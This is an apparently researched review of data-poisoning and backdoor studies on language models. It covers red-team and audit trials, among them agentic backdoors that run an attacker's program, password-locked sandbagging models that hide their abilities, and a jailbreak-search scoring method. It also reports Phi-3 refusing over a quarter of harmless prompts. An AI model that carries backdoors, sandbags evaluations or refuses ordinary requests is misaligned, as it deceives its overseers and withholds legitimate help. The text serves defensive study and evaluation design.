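In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples doesn't always decide the result on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a planted habit of answering in German when a prompt comes from someone called Michael. It reports that, with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The model adjusts its weights once per batch of 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one. With 1,500, each run's best result stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples and an average of 0.48 poisoned examples per batch.

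Souly and colleagues had found that, at the other extreme, poison was used less efficiently when batches were packed with it. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn a backdoor. Together, the results suggest that dilution matters a lot when there is barely enough poison but little when there is plenty. However, the 2026 experiment on clean data had only two runs per setting. The subtitle of *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), *Regime-Dependent Scaling Exponents*, also suggests that no single rule covers every case.

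Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined two questions the 2025 study had left open, whether poisoning could serve more dangerous goals and whether its effects would survive later training. They trained three sizes of model from scratch and turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and all later training data contained no poison. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

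The behaviour survived. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. A tester who had tried only the rare characters would have reported a much smaller danger.

These percentages also rely on a generous definition of success: the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent obeyed at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. This measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, and Hu and colleagues also report the rates for single attempts. But the 92.7% isn't comparable to the help-desk company's 72%, which counts single attempts.

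The studies also disagree about model size.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes, in weights | 600 million to 13 billion | 600 million to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Poison | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens in the main runs | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens |
| Goal | Gibberish after a trigger | Running an attacker's program after a trigger | Preferring one company to its rival, with no trigger |
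| Success means | A large rise in perplexity | At least one hit in 32 attempts | The model gives the favoured company's version a higher probability |
| Effect in larger models | About the same | Stronger: 13%, 52% and 93% with the file path | About the same after pre-training, weaker after fine-tuning |

Graf and colleagues found that the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, but the two experiments held different things constant. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so each saw the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text and kept the share of poison fixed, so larger models also saw more poison. The experiments also differed in their goals, later training and measures. A company can't apply either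 trend to its own model.

### Results that nobody could compare

Researchers who poisoned image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four well-known attacks in conditions close to the original ones. The attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

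Developers routinely flip and crop training images at random to make a classifier more reliable. The original experiments with the two strongest attacks did not include this step, and adding it cut the attacks' success rates from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. Another attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% against a more widely used type of network. Most of the attacks aimed at a single photograph also worked only on that exact photograph. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a mirror image of the target, the strongest attack's success rate fell to 7%.

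They also kept the share of poison at 1% while changing the size of the training set. The success rates moved in no consistent direction, and two of the attacks swapped ranks. Two experiments that each poison 1% of the data therefore aren't necessarily comparable, although most of the field used that percentage to compare experiments.

Some of the original experiments were very small, with 30 or 50 trials on the same pre-trained models, or ten trials in one case. One attack was tested mostly on frogs and aeroplanes, and the choice of classes strongly affected the results. For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the data fixed, chose targets at random and ran 100 trials for most tests, training a new classifier each time. No attack was best in every setting. One succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the model, but in only 8.5% when the attacker didn't.

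The choice of target is still a problem with language models. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes trying to change the beliefs of models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights by continuing their pre-training on false statements. The same few questions kept appearing among the most reliable, and another few among the least reliable, across model sizes, shares of poisoned data and learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). A tester who plants a single false fact may choose one that is easy to plant.

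The learning rate alone can change the result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The timing of the test also matters. Hu and colleagues saw little sign of their backdoor straight after pre-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, but it appeared after the next stage of clean training. A company that tested only the pre-trained model might have missed the backdoor.

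### What the tester knows about the trigger

To measure an attack success rate, the tester has to use the trigger. The result shows how strongly the model learned the backdoor. It takes a separate test to show whether defenders who don't know the trigger would find it, and published detection trials have included such tests.

A tester who knows the trigger still needs to try prompts without it. Hu and colleagues gave such prompts to their poisoned models, which ran the attacker's program in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also gave triggered prompts to models trained on clean data, which never ran the program. Without both checks, a model that often makes dangerous mistakes could look like a poisoned one. Souly and colleagues added near misses, phrases that resemble the trigger but should have no effect. If near misses also activate the backdoor, users may set it off by accident, which makes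 it more harmful but also easier to notice.

Testing variants that weren't in the poisoned data also helps. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used in testing didn't appear in the training data, so the models had learned a general rule rather than a list of paths. An exercise that repeats the exact phrase from the poisoned conversations can't show whether a model has generalized.

### Why the training run is the unit to repeat

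The help-desk company trained only one model on its corrupted batch. Suppose it now trains five more models on the same batch, changing only the random seed, and asks each one 100 questions with the trigger. The success rates are 10%, 80%, 75%, 15% and 70%, with a mean of 50%.

An analyst might treat the 500 answers as 500 independent observations. The 95% margin would then be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.044,

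or about 4 percentage points either way. But whatever made the first model learn the backdoor badly, such as the order of the examples, affected all 100 of its answers. The company has five independent observations of what this batch does to a model. Their standard deviation is 34.5 points, so the margin is

2.78 × 34.5 / √5 ≈ 43 points.

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs only roughly show how much results vary between runs. The mean could plausibly lie between 7% and 93%.

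Asking 10,000 questions per model instead of 100 would leave the margin at about 43 points, because nearly all the variation is between models. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the company would need roughly 48 runs, which at six hours each would take 12 days on one set of machines.

The mean also describes none of the five models, since the backdoor hardly works in two of them and works most of the time in the other three. For an attacker who gets one chance, the attack is closer to a gamble on a large effect than to a reliable way of getting a moderate one. The company should therefore report all five figures. The 43-point margin is itself approximate, because its formula is meant for results that cluster around the mean, and these don't.

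This makes the company's earlier repair harder to judge. After the builders limited the number of conversations per account, the success rate fell from 72% to 11%, but each figure came from a single training run. Two of the five unrepaired models had similarly low rates, 10% and 15%. The repair may have worked, or the second training run may have been one in which the backdoor would have failed to form anyway. To find out, the builders would have to train several models with the repair and several without it.

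*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a good way to separate the effects of poisoning from ordinary variation in training. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained a clean model and a poisoned model with the same seed, order of examples and insertion points, then trained a second clean model on the same data as the first but with a different seed. The difference between the two clean models shows how much ordinary training varies, and the poisoned model has to differ from its matched clean model by more than that to show an effect of poisoning. The researchers trained three such sets of models and took 275 measurements in each condition of each set, but did not count these measurements as separate training runs.

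Pre-training studies often use only three runs per setting, so an attack that works in all three could still fail in more than half of future runs. The main result from Souly and colleagues is stronger because it covers eight combinations of model and data, and all 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. If these count as repeats of the same experiment, an attack that worked in fewer than about 88% of runs would be unlikely to succeed in all 24. Hu and colleagues report some successes at the lowest share they tested, 0.0005% of tokens, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from single runs.

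### When a full test costs too much

Repeating pre-training takes a lot of computation, which grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the computation. The 13-billion-weight models in the 2025 study each needed nearly 500 times as much as the smallest ones, and companies now train far larger models.

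Banerjee and Aarne recommend poisoning exercises, but say in a footnote that they are "uncertain how to red team" pre-training poisoning. Later training might remove the planted behaviour, so a team would have to follow the model through its whole development to know whether the attack had worked. If the attack worked on a real model and the behaviour proved hard to remove, the developer might have to start again, at ruinous cost.

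A company can use several cheaper substitutes, each of which answers only some of the questions.

Small models suit poisoning tests because they let a team repeat the whole process, from poisoned pre-training to finished agent, as Hu and colleagues did. But the results are hard to apply to a large model. In their tests, the ordinary trigger succeeded 13% of the time in a model with 600 million weights and 93% of the time in a larger one. Testing three sizes is better than testing one because it shows a trend, but the trend may not continue.

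A team can also continue training a half-trained model on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, whose developers had published saved versions from many points in its training, along with the optimiser state. They could then test several mixtures of clean and poisoned data without starting over. The number of poisoned examples mattered most both in this experiment and in full pre-training. That gives some support to the method, although the attacks in the two experiments had different goals. Because the poison is added late, the test provides less evidence about a backdoor that has to survive most of pre-training.

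Testing with poisoned fine-tuning data takes even less compute. For the help-desk company, this tests the stage an attacker would target. For a developer worried about poisoned websites, it can exaggerate the danger, because little or no training follows the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of a fine-tuning run and followed it with clean data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. A fine-tuning test can also understate the danger, because fine-tuning data is usually much less varied than pre-training data, and a behavior learned from many kinds of text may last longer.

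A company could use a model that already has a backdoor instead of poisoning one itself. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English and French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pre-training, their developers added harmless triggers that make the models switch to French or German. The triggers work more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% in the larger ones. A company could put such a model through its own later training and see whether the triggers still work. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about 100 times the number in the 2025 study, so the company's training might remove a weaker backdoor even if it doesn't remove these.

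Testing whether an attacker can reach the training data and get past the filters doesn't require a trained model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly planting samples that the filters ought to catch, to check that nobody has weakened the filters. A red team could do this on a copy of the data pipeline and include harder samples. If half of them get through, the company finds the weakness before it trains a model.

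A developer could combine these methods by sending marked samples through the filters, training small models on as many samples as got through, and testing whether the poison survives in a borrowed model. This answers each question at a fraction of the cost. It doesn't test the whole attack, though, because the poison that passes the filters may not be the kind that a model learns well or keeps. Graf and colleagues' result on rewriting shows how much that can matter.

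### Keeping poisoned data and models

A red team that creates poisoned data has to prevent it from doing real harm. The most likely accident is that someone copies the wrong folder into next month's training data or deploys a model from the wrong directory. A poisoned model passes ordinary quality tests, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

The simplest protection is to choose a harmless goal. To learn whether a backdoor survives, a team can train a model to switch languages instead of writing insecure code. A harmless goal limits what the test can show, because a dangerous behavior may be harder or easier to plant, and safety training may target it directly. If a team needs a dangerous goal, it can make the details useless outside the test. Hu and colleagues, for example, used only made-up file paths.

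Red teams should also keep poison off the public internet. Graf and colleagues altered saved copies of web pages instead of posting live comments, which could have harmed other people. Someone might copy a live page into a training set, where the poisoned comment would remain even if the red team later deleted the original.

Inside the company, the team should keep poisoned files in separate storage that the normal training pipeline can't read, and record each file's hash. Before every real training run, the builders can check the new data against these hashes. This finds only exact copies, so they should also search the data for the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies log every change to training data and require more than one person to approve it, which would also help here. The release system should accept only model files whose hashes are on the signed list of approved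 versions. A poisoned model will fail this check even if someone has given it a harmless-looking name.

A poisoned model's answers need the same care. Banerjee and Aarne warn of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on its output, even when the output looks unrelated to those traits. This works only if both models come from the same base model. The help-desk company fine-tunes the same base every month on conversations that employees rated as helpful, so transcripts from the exercise could carry the backdoor into the real assistant. The builders should keep all the poisoned model's answers out of the fine-tuning data, even those that look normal.

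Backups and snapshots may also hold copies. Before the exercise, the company should decide who may see the material, how long to keep it, and who will confirm that every copy is gone. It may have good reason to keep one sealed copy, because nobody can repeat the test or check a later repair without it.

Researchers differ on how much to publish. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data to avoid helping attackers, while Hu and colleagues published their code. Withholding code and data makes it harder for others to check the result. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of government exercises and sharing anonymised lessons with the companies that took part. A company can usually describe its set-up in enough detail for readers to judge the result without revealing the trigger or the poisoned examples.

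### What a report should state

The report should make clear which questions the test answered and how far the result might apply elsewhere. The table shows what the help-desk company could write about its corrupted batch, including the five extra training runs.

| The report should state | Help-desk company's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which of the four questions the test answered, and what it assumed | Attackers reached the data through ordinary accounts. The batch check caught the poison; the builders then trained on it deliberately. The model learned the behaviour in most runs. No further training follows before deployment. |
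| Training stage, model and size | Monthly fine-tuning of the reference model, with its version, number of weights and hash |
| Number of poisoned items and their share, with the total | 40 of 2,000 conversations, or 2%; also the count in tokens |
| How the poison was spread, and the training settings | Random order; batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data |
| Goal, and what counts as one success | The answer waives the identity check; one attempt per question |
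| Type of trigger, and who knew it | A rare phrase; the red team and controller knew it, and the analysts did not |
| Number of training runs, and what changed between them | Five, with the same data and different random seeds |
| Result of every run, with the margin calculated from runs | 10%, 80%, 75%, 15% and 70%; mean 50%, plus or minus 43 points |
| Comparison with clean training | One run on a clean batch: 1 success in 100; more clean runs needed |
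| Behaviour without the trigger | 178 of 200 ordinary questions right in the first poisoned model, 181 in the clean one; near misses not tested |
| Failed attempts and settings tried first | None; the team fixed the batch and the questions before training |
| Where the poisoned material is now | One sealed copy, with a named owner and a deletion date; transcripts excluded from future training |

The share of poison needs a definition because it can be measured against the clean data or the total. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* sets the poison as a fraction of the clean tokens and converts it into a fraction of the total. Poison equal to 5% of the clean data is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of the total. The actual share could differ slightly from the planned one because the researchers inserted whole sequences. They prepared the data for their clean models in the same way,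 with the amount of poison set to zero, so that an effect of the preparation wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the poison.

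## What have published trials found?

Researchers and companies have tried parts of a purple exercise on AI systems, but none of the trials described here had attackers, security operations staff and model builders working on the same attack. Microsoft has attacked and repaired the same models over several rounds. In other trials, one team planted a behaviour in a model and another team looked for it. The second team often failed to find it, and with language models it usually needed hints about what to look for.

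### Repeated attack and repair at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The red team only finds risks, and the teams that own the products develop the fixes. This is closer to handing over a report than to the joint work of a purple exercise.

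Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly describe attacks, and only one of their five case studies includes a repair. In that case, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious file could make the application send requests to internal systems that the attacker could not reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether the red team repeated the attack, or whether anyone in security operations noticed the first one.

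"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" argues for purple teaming methods on economic grounds. Nobody can make an AI system completely secure, so the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A repair can also create a new weakness, which a team that attacks only once will miss. The paper concludes that methods which keep attacking and defending "may be more effective" than a single round of red teaming, but it gives no measurements to support this.

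*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes what Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle, which it used on Phi-3, a family of language models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion weights. The builders assembled safety data, trained the models on it and measured the results. A red team that worked independently of the builders attacked the most promising versions. The builders then used the measurements and the red team's findings to decide what to fix in the next round. After "several rounds", the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers, on average, to prompts that the red team had used.

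The 75% reduction in harmful answers is large, but repeated rounds of red teaming may not have caused much of it. Microsoft compared models with and without safety training, so the figure includes the effect of public safety data, which needs no red team. If the share of harmful answers had fallen from 40% to 12% after the first round and to 10% after the last, for example, the overall reduction would still have been 75%, but nearly all of it would have come from the first round. Separate figures for each round would show whether the later ones were worth the effort.

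The choice of prompts may also make the result look better than it should. The builders created some of the training data in response to the red team's reports, so the models may have been trained on prompts similar to those in the test. In the invented help-desk exercise, reworded prompts got past a repair more often than the original ones. A later Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE, had a similar gap. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks, but it produced violent content and hate speech in all four languages tested when the red team drew it into role play over several messages.

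Safety training can also make a model less useful. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the middle-sized Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% (66) of the harmless ones. The largest model refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Without scores for the same models from before the break-fix cycle, nobody can tell how many of the wrong refusals the cycle caused.

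Meta was early to use the word "purple" for AI, in Purple Llama, a project for openly available models. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Toward an Autonomous Purple Teaming Framework for Security and Safety*, describe its main elements as shared safety benchmarks, red teaming by the community and standard guardrails, which are filters and rules around a model. Attackers and defenders can both use these elements, but they are not an exercise in which a company's defenders watch an attack and respond to it. The name alone is therefore poor evidence that such an exercise has taken place.

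### A game with five suspect models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team hid behaviour in models and another looked for it. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that a model looks less dangerous than it is.

The red team of three or four people fine-tuned five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The password works like a backdoor's trigger, except that it turns the bad behaviour off. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A referee made sure that both kinds met strict definitions. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage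 points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it was fine-tuned from.

The blue team was the same size and had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours. It could question the models and examine their inner workings but could not train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

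Calling every model benign would have been right for three of the five. But five models are too few to rank the methods, because tossing a coin for each one would give two or fewer right answers half the time. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no general detection rate.

The blue team's misses are more informative than its detections, because the team knew that some of the models might be sandbagging and spent the equivalent of six weeks of one person's work looking. As in a joint exercise, these misses point to a real gap in detection.

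The result also depended on how hard the red team tried. In a practice game, the red team made only a token effort, and the blue team, with only 40 person-hours available, caught one of two sandbaggers mostly by reading answers and varying its prompts. For the main game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their poor scores look natural. A company that plants a crude backdoor and finds it could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that its inspection methods are sound.

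Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger to full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

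After the game, the two teams worked together, as in the EU's tests of banks. They tried more methods, this time knowing the answers, and several looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence, because someone who knows which models a method should pick out can keep adjusting it until it does.

The 2025 sandbagging game was modelled on one that Anthropic researchers had published in March 2025, in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model without knowing what it was. The later game added benign decoys. This difference matters when judging any success in the earlier kind of game, because an auditor who suspects every model can't make a false accusation if every model has something hidden. In the later game, the same suspicion led to three false accusations.

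### One altered model and its clean twin

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* by Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), the red team gave the blue team two similar models in each of six rounds, having altered the behaviour of only one. Auditors seldom have this advantage. The blue team had to identify the altered model and, if possible, work out what was wrong with it. A guess would be right half the time. The red team also gave hints to imitate the clues that users or auditors might come across.

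| Round | What the blue team could use | Difference between the two models | What the blue team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classifiers with their weights | One labels any image with a small red triangle as a truck | The best method was right 82% of the time, and 100% with a hint |
| 2 | Image classifiers with their weights | One has had no training against altered images | The same method was always right, without hints |
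| 3 | A chatbot, through prompts only | One has secret instructions and invented user data | Prompts revealed all the instructions, without hints |
| 4 | Language models with their weights | One claims that incurable diseases have cures | One model had an adapter and the other did not; with a hint, cancer stories had happier endings |
| 5 | Language models with their weights | One promotes a detergent brand | With hints, conversations and emoji brought out the brand |
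| 6 | Language models with their weights | One has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | With a strong hint, a comparison on book titles revealed the loss |

The best method for images changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then compares how poorly the two models perform. It was good at identifying the altered model but never reconstructed the red triangle. A company could use such a result to reject a model, but its defenders still wouldn't know which images to watch for.

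Other methods did much worse. Adding random noise to the images gave 58% correct answers, and another technique gave 43%. A method that compared which pixels influenced each model was right for 11 of 15 pairs, but the plausible range for its accuracy is 48% to 89%, which includes guessing. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the number of pairs varied. Balappanawar and colleagues list ten pairs for the first round, but some of their results are out of 15 and one is out of 50.

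In round 4, the red team gave the model away partly by accident. It had fine-tuned only one of the models with an adapter, which the blue team saw as soon as it looked at the structure. This clue would be of little use to a real company, since harmless fine-tuning leaves adapters too. The blue team failed to work out the false medical advice from its hints.

The secret instructions in round 3 were easier to find than most of the trained behaviour because they were ordinary text in the model's input, and the blue team could trick the model into repeating them. When training spreads a behaviour across the weights, there is no such text to repeat, so finding hidden instructions is weak evidence that a team can also find poisoning.

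### What data, weights and a clean model add

One of the most useful hints in the twin trial was that too many training images were labelled as trucks. In round 1, trucks made up 10% of the images in the clean data but 28% in the poisoned data, because the red team had added triangles to a fifth of all the images and labelled them as trucks. When the blue team learned about this imbalance and concentrated on trucks, the success rate of its best method rose from 82% to 100%.

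Anyone with the data could have found the imbalance in a minute by counting the labels. The blue team had to infer it from the finished model, using much more elaborate methods. In a purple exercise, the model builders have the data and can count the labels. This helps only against crude poisoning, because an attacker who corrupted 0.1% of the images would barely change the count.

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. In the three rounds with openly available language models, the blue team examined attention, individual layers, internal features and the final output layer, but most of this produced noise or weak evidence. Talking to the models worked better once the team knew roughly what to ask about. In the sandbagging game, the blue team did better once it could train the models, which requires either the weights or a supplier's fine-tuning service. The teams had different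 tasks and models, so these results don't show how much access to the weights helps in general.

Neither trial tested the value of a clean model directly, because the blue team always had one. In the sandbagging game, it was a weaker model that the blue team knew to be benign, which is a poor baseline when the sandbaggers have learned to imitate a weaker model. In the twin trial, the clean model was nearly identical to the altered one, but the blue team still needed hints in most rounds with language models.

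Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose comparing a suspect model with a clean model that isn't its twin. They take a public model they trust, possibly from a different family, and fine-tune it until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those on which they still differ.

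In one trial, researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by the difference between the models. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with more credit for placing relevant groups near the top of the first ten. Scores for eight models with backdoors, four of them made by other researchers, were between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The highest-ranked prompts can therefore give an auditor a good idea of what to investigate, even if none contains the exact trigger.

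The method works only if the trusted model is clean and some of the test prompts resemble the trigger. A language model wrote most of the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups related to the trigger themselves, because they expected any large collection to contain some. They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to hide the difference. The attacker could not hide it without weakening the backdoor. But the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and an outside red team might find an attack that works.

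### Scanning for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A company that downloads a model may have no clean version of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for such cases that needs neither the trigger nor a description of the planted behaviour. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how it does this.

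1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation. This can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger in them.
2. It picks out short pieces of this text as possible triggers.
3. It puts each piece into ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable, because the model is about to give the attacker's chosen answer.
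4. It returns a ranked list of suspects.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single piece is enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors that Microsoft had planted. AI News, a trade publication, reports that 47 models had backdoors. In 41 of them the backdoor always produced the same output, and the scanner found 36 of these, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

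With these numbers, the true detection rate for similar backdoors could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. The false alarm rate is less certain, because 13 clean models can't rule out a rate as high as 23%. Even at a rate of 5%, a company that scanned 1,000 models would have to investigate about 50 harmless ones.

Microsoft lists limits to its scanner that are serious for some of the attacks discussed earlier. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a supplier's model that a company reaches only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can produce thousands of different programs, and Microsoft's results for this kind of backdoor are promising but early. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

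A separate team, Haselhorst and colleagues, took 512 text samples from their own backdoored model and found only one related to the backdoor. This casts some doubt on the scanner's starting assumption that backdoored models leak such examples. They didn't test the whole scanner, though, and a single leaked example might be enough for it. The result still suggests that how much a model leaks depends on how the attacker trained it, and that a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove a model is clean. A company choosing a reference model could use a scan in addition to checking where the model came from, but not as a replacement.

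### An automated attacker and defender

AutoPT (Autonomous Purple Teaming) is a research project funded by the South Korean government. Park and colleagues want two programs to do the work of the red and blue teams in a continuous loop. The attacking program would look for prompts that bypass a model's restrictions and send the defending program a numerical description of each weakness. The defending program would use these descriptions to retrain its filters, and the attacking program would then search again.

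The attacking program needs to know whether a prompt is getting closer to success, even when the model still refuses. For this it uses a token control score, which compares the model's first word in reply to a plain harmful request, *P*, and to the same request with a jailbreak, *P*\*:

score = (*Z*ₚ[*r*] − *Z*ₚ\*[*r*]) − (*Z*ₚ[*c*] − *Z*ₚ\*[*c*]).

*Z* is the number the model assigns to a possible next word, and more likely words get higher numbers. *r* is the most likely word that begins a refusal, and *c* is the most likely word that begins a compliant answer. If a jailbreak lowers *Z* for *r* from 9 to 5 and raises *Z* for *c* from 3 to 6, the score is (9 − 5) − (3 − 6) = 7. A higher score means a bigger shift towards compliance.

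The case study for this part comes from earlier work by two members of the team. They used a version of the score to guide an automated search for jailbreaks against three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At best, the search succeeded 95% of the time, with about half as many queries as an older program. The other success rates may have been much lower.

The paper's defensive case study, presented as a defence against backdoors, checks whether a model has been tampered with. The model's owner trains a small add-on so that the model gives secret answers to secret, random-looking questions. Later, the owner asks the questions again. If too many answers have changed, somebody has altered the model. Unlike a hash, this check works without access to the model's files, but it misses any backdoor that was there from the start. Park and colleagues assert that any change to the model would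 break the secret answers, but they report no detection rate. A small, targeted change might well leave the answers intact.

The two case studies also address different problems. The attacking program in one finds prompts that a filter should block, while the defence in the other tests whether anyone has changed the model's weights, so it could not use those prompts. The loop, in which filters retrain after every attack, remains a proposal without results. It may also give attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that defences that learn from collected attacks can be poisoned.

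### Plans for tests on military vehicles

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has planned some of the most realistic exercises, under a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and know how the system works inside. SABER is meant to test how well such attacks work in military operations. It will build a model red team to attack existing self-driving ground vehicles and drones.

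The programme lasts 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* sets out the stages, based on an interview with the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian. Nine months of tests on ground vehicles follow four months of planning, with four exercises that establish baseline measurements for both red and blue teams. The teams then repeat the work with drones, and a final stage turns the lessons into written procedures.

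DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the organisers will vary how much information they give out about the system under attack to measure how much access matters, a question the auditing games left open. If they also keep the system and the task the same, they could measure this much more cleanly than by comparing the twin trial with the sandbagging game.

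SABER does not appear to have published any results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques and tools. If the 24 months began around then, the tests on ground vehicles would run until early 2027. DARPA's programme page still describes the security risks of battlefield AI in real operations as "largely unknown".

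### How the trials were designed

The table compares the trials with a purple exercise of the kind run at the invented help-desk company.

| Trial | Attackers | Security operations | Model builders | Was the model restored? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's product tests | Yes | No role described | Product teams made repairs afterwards | Not reported | None |
| Phi-3 | Yes | No role described | Yes, between attacks | No; each round built on earlier ones | Models without safety training; other companies' models |
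| Sandbagging game | Yes | No; researchers formed the blue team | The red team made the models | The same five models served for both phases | Three benign models and a weaker reference |
| Twin trial | Yes | No; researchers formed the blue team | The red team made the models | The red team supplied new pairs | A clean twin |
| Microsoft's scanner | Researchers planted the backdoors | No | The same researchers | Not needed, since scanning changes nothing | 13 clean models |
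| AutoPT | A program | No | No separate role | Not reported | An older attack program; none for the defence |
| SABER (planned) | Yes | Blue teams take part; their tasks are unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Different amounts of information |

The biggest difference between the auditing games and a full exercise is that the games included no security operations staff. The "blue team" in these games is a group of researchers whose only task for days or weeks is to find out what is wrong with a few suspect models. Operations staff have a stream of logs to monitor, many other systems to protect and no particular reason to suspect the model. The games show how hard it is to inspect a model, but the researchers did not measure how long it took to detect or contain an attack while a model was in use.

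The lack of restoring between tests matters less than it may seem. Microsoft wanted to improve Phi-3 rather than compare separate attacks, so discarding each round's repairs would have made no sense. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's second phase is easier to interpret because the five models stayed the same. But the team had already spent 160 person-hours on those models, so its better result may partly reflect experience as well as the permission to train. The organisers limited this effect by not telling the blue team its score between the phases.

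The comparison groups suit the questions the researchers asked, because benign decoys and clean twins show whether a method can tell an altered model from a normal one. To learn whether a purple exercise is better than a separate red team test, an organisation would need to try both on copies of the same system, with equally skilled teams and equal working time, and then have new attackers test the repaired copies. None of these trials did that. The Phi-3 trial comes closest because its builders and attackers took turns over several rounds, but Microsoft didn't run a version in which the builders received only one report.
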